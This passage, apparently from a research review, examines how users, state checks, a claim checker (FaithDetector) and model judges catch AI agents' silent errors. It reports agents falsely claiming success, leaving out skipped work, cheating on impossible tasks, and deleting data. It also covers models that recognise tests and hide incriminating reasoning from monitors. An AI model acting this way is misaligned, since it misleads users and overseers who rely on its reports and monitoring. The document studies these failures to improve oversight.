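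In the survey afterwards, 81% of participants agreed that these checks reduced errors, but this is their opinion, and the main results concern time and preference. The method for choosing the checkpoints also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise that it is wrong. Once the user approves a result, the system treats every earlier step as correct, so if the user has missed a silent error, a later search for the problem will start after the step that caused it.

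### Prompts to think before accepting

An interface can prompt users to examine the agent's work without showing them more information. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft.

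One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group got both prompts, and a fourth got neither.

People who got the assumptions prompt accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who got the what-if prompt. But neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt, so the assumptions prompt may have helped, the what-if prompt may have done harm, or both. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly improve their judgements.

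A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the odds of an accurate judgement with the assumptions prompt were 0.45 times the odds without a prompt. This would mean that the prompt made people's judgements worse. The analysis also found that people judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones. Both findings are the opposite of the raw results. An analysis that predicted mistakes instead of accurate judgements would explain both differences. The published figures therefore do not show whether the prompt helps.

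Interviews with 12 other people suggest that prompting users with questions might help them find errors by leading them to check the source material, even though the questions provide no evidence themselves. To answer the questions, some people went back to source material they had barely looked at. One realised that the plan assumed information the source did not contain.

Prompts of this kind can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which they made people more likely to follow a machine's mistakes.

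### Marking uncertain steps

Marking doubtful passages could reduce how much a user has to check. *U-Lens* (2026) compared two ways of marking long AI answers when readers could make only five checks. The more elaborate version cut the average time from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes. Readers judged correctly in 72.5% of checks with the elaborate version and 62.5% with the simpler one, but this difference was not significant. Since both versions had marks, the comparison cannot show whether marks are better than none.

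*MUSE* (2026) tested a system that warns users about possible mistakes by data-analysis agents. People worked faster with it and felt more confident in the results. That would be an improvement only if the results were also more accurate. The warnings closest to flagging unstated assumptions were about how the agent had interpreted the subject or the structure of the data. Users paid less attention to these than to other warnings, and they led to two revisions and one question.

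A more basic weakness of marks based on the agent's own confidence is that the agent can be confident when it is wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), two models' stated confidence averaged above 0.84 at the step where they first went wrong. Fewer than one in ten of those runs succeeded. A display that highlighted only steps with a confidence below 0.8 would probably leave many of these errors unmarked and make them look safer by comparison.

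A model's word-by-word probabilities can fail in the same way. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a made-up cooking procedure that the model generated with high confidence throughout, so the method found no weak point to flag. The paper concludes that such errors "require external evidence".

Even an accurate warning may not keep people careful for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, any extra care people took after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly.

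### New evidence and rearranged evidence

Some aids show users the agent's results or the original material, while others reorganise the agent's account of its work. If that account leaves out an error, a reorganised version will leave it out too, so aids that add evidence should help users catch more errors.

| Aid | What it gives the user | Effect on errors caught | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
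| Redesigned trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Mostly the agent's account, with links to websites | None: 13 of 24 with either display | Errors found faster, and more confidence in accepted wrong answers |
| Live pages (Zhang and colleagues) | The pages themselves | 17 to 19 of 28, not significant | Less time and effort |
| Editing the plan (He and colleagues) | The agent's intentions | A few flawed plans repaired, some good ones spoiled | More workload, less confidence |
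| Approving each action (He and colleagues) | The agent's actual choices and results | Clear gain on one task of six | More workload, less confidence |
| Checks along the way (Zhou and colleagues) | Results partway through | Not established | Less time |
| Assumptions prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | No evidence, but a reason to look for some | Unclear | No significant change in overall workload |
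| Uncertainty marks (*U-Lens*) | A suggestion of where to look | Judgements somewhat better, not significant | Less time |

The results weakly support this distinction. The clearest gain came when people could see which itinerary the agent had chosen. The live pages did slightly better than the redesigned trace, but the difference was two answers, and the redesigned trace also included links to the original websites. Showing people the AI's error worked well in the earlier maze experiment, but a maze is much easier to check than a research answer.

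Rearranging the trace can still help users find an error it contains if they are looking for one, as it did in *From Watching to Steering*. But someone returning to a finished task first has to suspect that there is an error.

Saving time also helps, unless the user accepts a wrong answer sooner and with more confidence.

A more direct test would give two groups the same checklist in the same layout. One group's check marks would come from the agent's account, and the other's from the records or pages themselves. If the second group caught more errors, it would be because of the source of the evidence, since nothing else about the display would differ.

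## Whether automatic checks and newer models remove the problem

A better display shows users where to look for errors, but software can also check for them automatically. Researchers have tried comparing the environment's state with the goal, comparing each claim in the agent's report with the records of its work, and asking another AI model to judge the run. If misleading reports are the main reason people miss errors, both these checks and more honest models should remove much of the problem.

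### Comparing the final state with the goal

Before the run, someone writes down what should be true afterwards. When the agent finishes, a program compares the files or database with that description, ignoring the agent's own account of what it did. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench grades runs this way. For the sales manager, the description might be that the database has 40 new records, every field matches the spreadsheet, and no other record has changed.

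This check is the most reliable way to catch a false success claim because confident wording doesn't affect it. The description is hard to write, though, because someone making a one-off request often doesn't know the right answer in advance, as a benchmark designer does. Copying records is an unusually easy case because the spreadsheet supplies the answer, and a research brief has no equivalent.

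An agent can also reach the right final state while breaking rules along the way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on agent runs that had passed a related benchmark. Between 27% and 78% of those runs broke the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. Checks also have to cover what the agent should leave alone. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment passed its test because nobody had thought to test for deletions.

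### Comparing each claim with the records

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector that needs no right answer in advance. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a coding agent's report with the conversation, commands and results that came before it:

1. It picks out the claims in the report that the records could support or contradict.
2. It looks for the evidence that bears on each claim.
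3. It compares the two, using the researchers' categories of false and unsupported claims as a guide. For example, it considers whether a test result belongs to the version of the program that the agent named.
4. It labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence and a reason.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this procedure helped by also giving GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and asking only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They labelled 2,356 claims from 409 reports by hand and scored both methods on them. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

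| Measure | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Recall of unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Precision of the flags | 90.9% | 78.7% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines them, and is low if either is low:

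F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. Most claims were faithful and easy to recognize as such, which raises the macro-F1 of both methods, so recall is a better measure of how many errors would still reach the user.

About 21% of the claims were unfaithful. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were unfaithful, compared with about 10% of those that the single question did not flag. A developer could therefore rely more on a claim that FaithDetector did not flag, though it still missed 63 unfaithful claims.

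In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, but the single-question check did not. In another report, an agent said that installing a project's packages had created package-lock.json. The file had not existed before, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it. FaithDetector raised a false alarm because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards.

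These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers' labels may share some of the detector's mistakes, and the scores exclude claims that the researchers could not settle from the records. Such claims are fairly common. Yang and colleagues could not work out exactly what was wrong with 56 of the 395 disputed claims they studied, because the records did not show the state of the work. They have also not tested whether developers make better decisions when they see the detector's flags.

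FaithDetector checks only what the agent wrote, so an agent can pass by leaving things out. In OverclaimBench, for example, many agents never mentioned the files they had skipped. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents only to avoid false claims would encourage such omissions. They suggest also penalising reports that hedge too much or withdraw claims about work the agent really did. They add that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

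### Asking another model to judge

The easiest check to set up is to show a second model the run and ask whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested this on tau2-bench with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each gave a verdict and a confidence level, which he turned into a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

He measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. He tried telling the judges to check a list of criteria, to go through the run turn by turn, or to look only at the customer's requests and the tools' output. He also gave three of them the benchmark's full description of the task, which the agent had not seen. None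 of these changes raised the score above 0.64.

False claims of success, such as "Your refund has been processed," seem to have misled the judges, as they might mislead a customer. Advani compared failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which it reported failure. Three judges rated the first group as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agent's closing message can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, but DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse and Llama hardly changed. The agent may have expressed the same confidence earlier in the conversation, or the judges may have been poor at following what the tools had done.

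A much simpler program did better. It counted words and word pairs in each run, gave more weight to the distinctive ones, and learned from labelled examples which of them went with false success. It scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training and took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The program's usefulness depends on how many runs a person can review. In 1,000 runs where the agent either succeeded or falsely said it had, about 70 would be false successes at the rate in Advani's data. Someone who reviewed the 100 runs the program ranked as most suspicious would find about 50 of these false successes and miss about 20. The other 50 runs they reviewed would be false alarms.

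Advani reports that the program catches 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge when it also flags a tenth of the runs. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two were tested on different mixes of runs. His precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the program's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on this mix, and the program still scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.64.

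The program is trained to recognize how false claims of success tend to be worded, but it does not check whether the refund exists. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, he rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both the program and the judges in roughly 20–25% of cases.

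His results on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, are less informative. He had three judges rate failed runs from a list of the agent's requests to the apps, and measured how well their ratings separated false successes from admitted failures. Because all of the runs had failed, a perfect judge of completion would have rated them similarly and scored near 0.5, so GPT-4o's best score of 0.54 isn't evidence of a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which suggests that it found the false successes more convincing than the admitted failures. A simple program scored 0.95, but a real monitor wouldn't need help telling these groups apart, because the agent had already recorded each run as "success" or "fail".

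The program's most useful clues on AppWorld still suggest a simple check. In many false successes, the agent did nothing but read information repeatedly and then declare the task finished. If the task was to place an order and the agent never sent one, software can flag the failure without judging the agent's language.

Advani's judges were also older than the model in FaithDetector, and the tasks differ too much to compare the scores. But FaithDetector did better than asking the same model a single question, which shows that a model can be a much better judge when it has to match each claim with evidence.

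### Who caught what in a mixed team

Automatic checks usually work alongside a person, so it matters whether the two find the same errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) examined this in three sessions at a US national laboratory, totalling more than 50 hours of activity. One scientist directed a team of agents that used X-rays to map how tiny particles had arranged themselves in thin films. A lead agent passed tasks to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew plots.

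Afterwards, AI models used the complete transcripts to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught 41–48%, including many of its own. The scientist caught someone else's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of corrections across the three sessions.

The scientist tended to notice results that looked wrong. In one case, the agents had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and an agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. Checking the lead agent's statement against the records could easily have missed this fault, because the setting really was 0.01 mm but had no effect.

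The scientist also found that the agents had calculated particle orientations from data without a valid peak, which the calculation requires. Another time, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure, and the agents traced this to a bias in how they chose the next point.

The agents were good at catching mistakes they could check against a file or a calculation. The lead agent corrected the scientist's wrong data folder, caught a value that was off by a factor of ten, and pointed to the files on disk when the scientist said that no data had arrived yet. Another agent used a calibration measurement to show that the scientist's figure for the sample-to-detector distance was inaccurate.

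This suggests that people and agents are useful checks on each other because they look at different evidence. The transcripts can't show how many errors the team missed, only those that somebody caught. The same scientist took part in all three sessions and knew what a sensible plot should look like. Someone without that knowledge might have accepted the coarse grid.

### What each check would miss

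The table shows how differently the three checks would handle the silent errors in the earlier example of the sales manager's task.

| What the agent did | State compared with the goal | Claims compared with the records | Another model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied 37 records and reported 40 | Catches it if the goal includes the number | Catches it if the log shows 37 | May believe the report |
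| Copied all 40 but swapped the addresses | Catches it if the goal covers each field | Likely to miss it, because "all 40 records copied" is true | May catch it by comparing the fields |
| Left out phone numbers and cited an invented policy | Catches the missing numbers but not the invented policy | Should question the policy, because nothing in the records supports it | May accept the official-sounding reason |
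| Copied six closed accounts that the manager did not want | Misses it unless the goal excludes them | Misses it, because the report is accurate | Misses it unless it questions the request |

The last error is the hardest to catch because the agent misread what the manager wanted. A second model sees the same short request and may misread it the same way. It might still notice that some accounts are closed and ask whether to include them, but the manager would have to answer, because checking the agent's work against its records cannot reveal a preference she has not expressed.

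Automatic checks can also give false reassurance. The manager could take a green mark that means "the records support this report" to mean "this is what you asked for". The check's label would need to make clear which of these it tested.

### What developers report about newer models

Independent checks might matter less if newer agents made fewer false claims. AI companies publish a system card, a document describing a model's tests and known risks, with each major model. These cards contain encouraging results, but most of the published figures cover broader or related kinds of misbehaviour rather than false claims specifically. The table includes only comparisons in which both models took the same test. Cheating on an impossible task means getting around its rules or tests instead of admitting that it cannot be done.

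| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
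| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour on over 54,000 internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: about half as many |

The Claude figures come from *Reward Hacking*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a model the company released to selected organisations in April 2026. They are relevant because a user may mistake a successful cheat for a solution. Another part of the summary, *Section 4a*, lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Such claims are closer to false claims of task success, but the phrase does not show how often the model still made them.

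The GPT-6 Astra result is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Misaligned behaviour includes many things besides false reports, such as exceeding the limits of a task, so the number of false reports may have fallen by more than half or by less. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

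Improvement has not been steady. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5, released in June, behaved in 886 sessions of everyday work inside the company. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Yet Anthropic had found in an automated assessment that the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A model can therefore score well on average and still have habits that lead to errors users miss.

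Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It was more willing to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to. This differs from falsely claiming success unprompted, but it shows that a newer model can be less honest in some respects.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, came out on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that they communicate more clearly than earlier versions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that the model sometimes stops long tasks before the work is done and ends with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. This is inconvenient, but the user can see that the work is unfinished, which is an improvement if an earlier model would have written "all done" with three records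 missing. The guide does not report how often this happens.

Some subtler errors have persisted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Like its predecessors, Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new an idea was. In one part of the exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Such users would struggle to check the model's work by redoing it.

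By contrast, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", where mistakes are easier to detect because the results can be checked. The two findings come from very different tests, but they are consistent with the worry that models improve fastest where their errors are easiest to catch.

A model may also behave better in a test than it does at work. Anthropic found signs that its models had recognised a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema discusses these figures and points out that Anthropic's system card gives little information about whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse. Audits can also miss serious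 problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

Newer models could make some checks harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, so a monitor that looks for admissions there might catch less. Checks that compare commands, files and database records would not have this weakness, because they do not depend on what the model writes about itself.

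### Fewer errors or subtler ones

The optimistic argument is that a better agent makes fewer errors, so users have fewer to miss. The pessimistic one is that the remaining errors are rarer and subtler, so users catch a smaller share of them. Both can be true at once, because:

missed errors = errors × (1 − catch rate)

The figures in the table are invented.

| Agent | Errors per 100 tasks | Catch rate | Missed errors per 100 tasks |
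|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Much better agent, equally noticeable errors | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Much better agent, subtler errors | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Slightly better agent, subtler errors | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |

With the older agent, the user misses 6 errors per 100 tasks. If a newer agent makes fewer than 6 errors per 100 tasks, she will miss fewer even if she catches none of them. A large enough drop in errors therefore helps her however subtle the remaining errors are, but a small drop can leave her worse off if those errors are harder to catch.

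Catch rates may well fall, since people tend to become complacent about reliable systems, and Laban and colleagues' document tests suggested that better models make mistakes that are harder to notice. But researchers do not seem to have measured how catch rates change from one generation of agents to the next, so the 10% in the table could be much too low or much too high.

Developers' complaints are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues note that inaccurate self-reports have made up a growing share of the problems developers raise in coding logs. That could mean agents make more false reports, or that they make fewer other mistakes. Suppose an older agent makes six visible errors and four silent ones per 100 tasks, and its replacement makes one visible error and three silent ones. The silent share rises from 40% to 75%, although the new agent makes fewer errors of both kinds.

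People also delegate more to better agents. If the manager gives the much better agent five times as many tasks and catches only 10% of its errors, she will miss 9 errors in the time she used to miss 6. But she will also get five times as much work done, so she may reasonably prefer this. She takes a bigger risk if the agent seems so reliable at copying records that she starts giving it work where a single error does far more harm, such as refunds or contracts.
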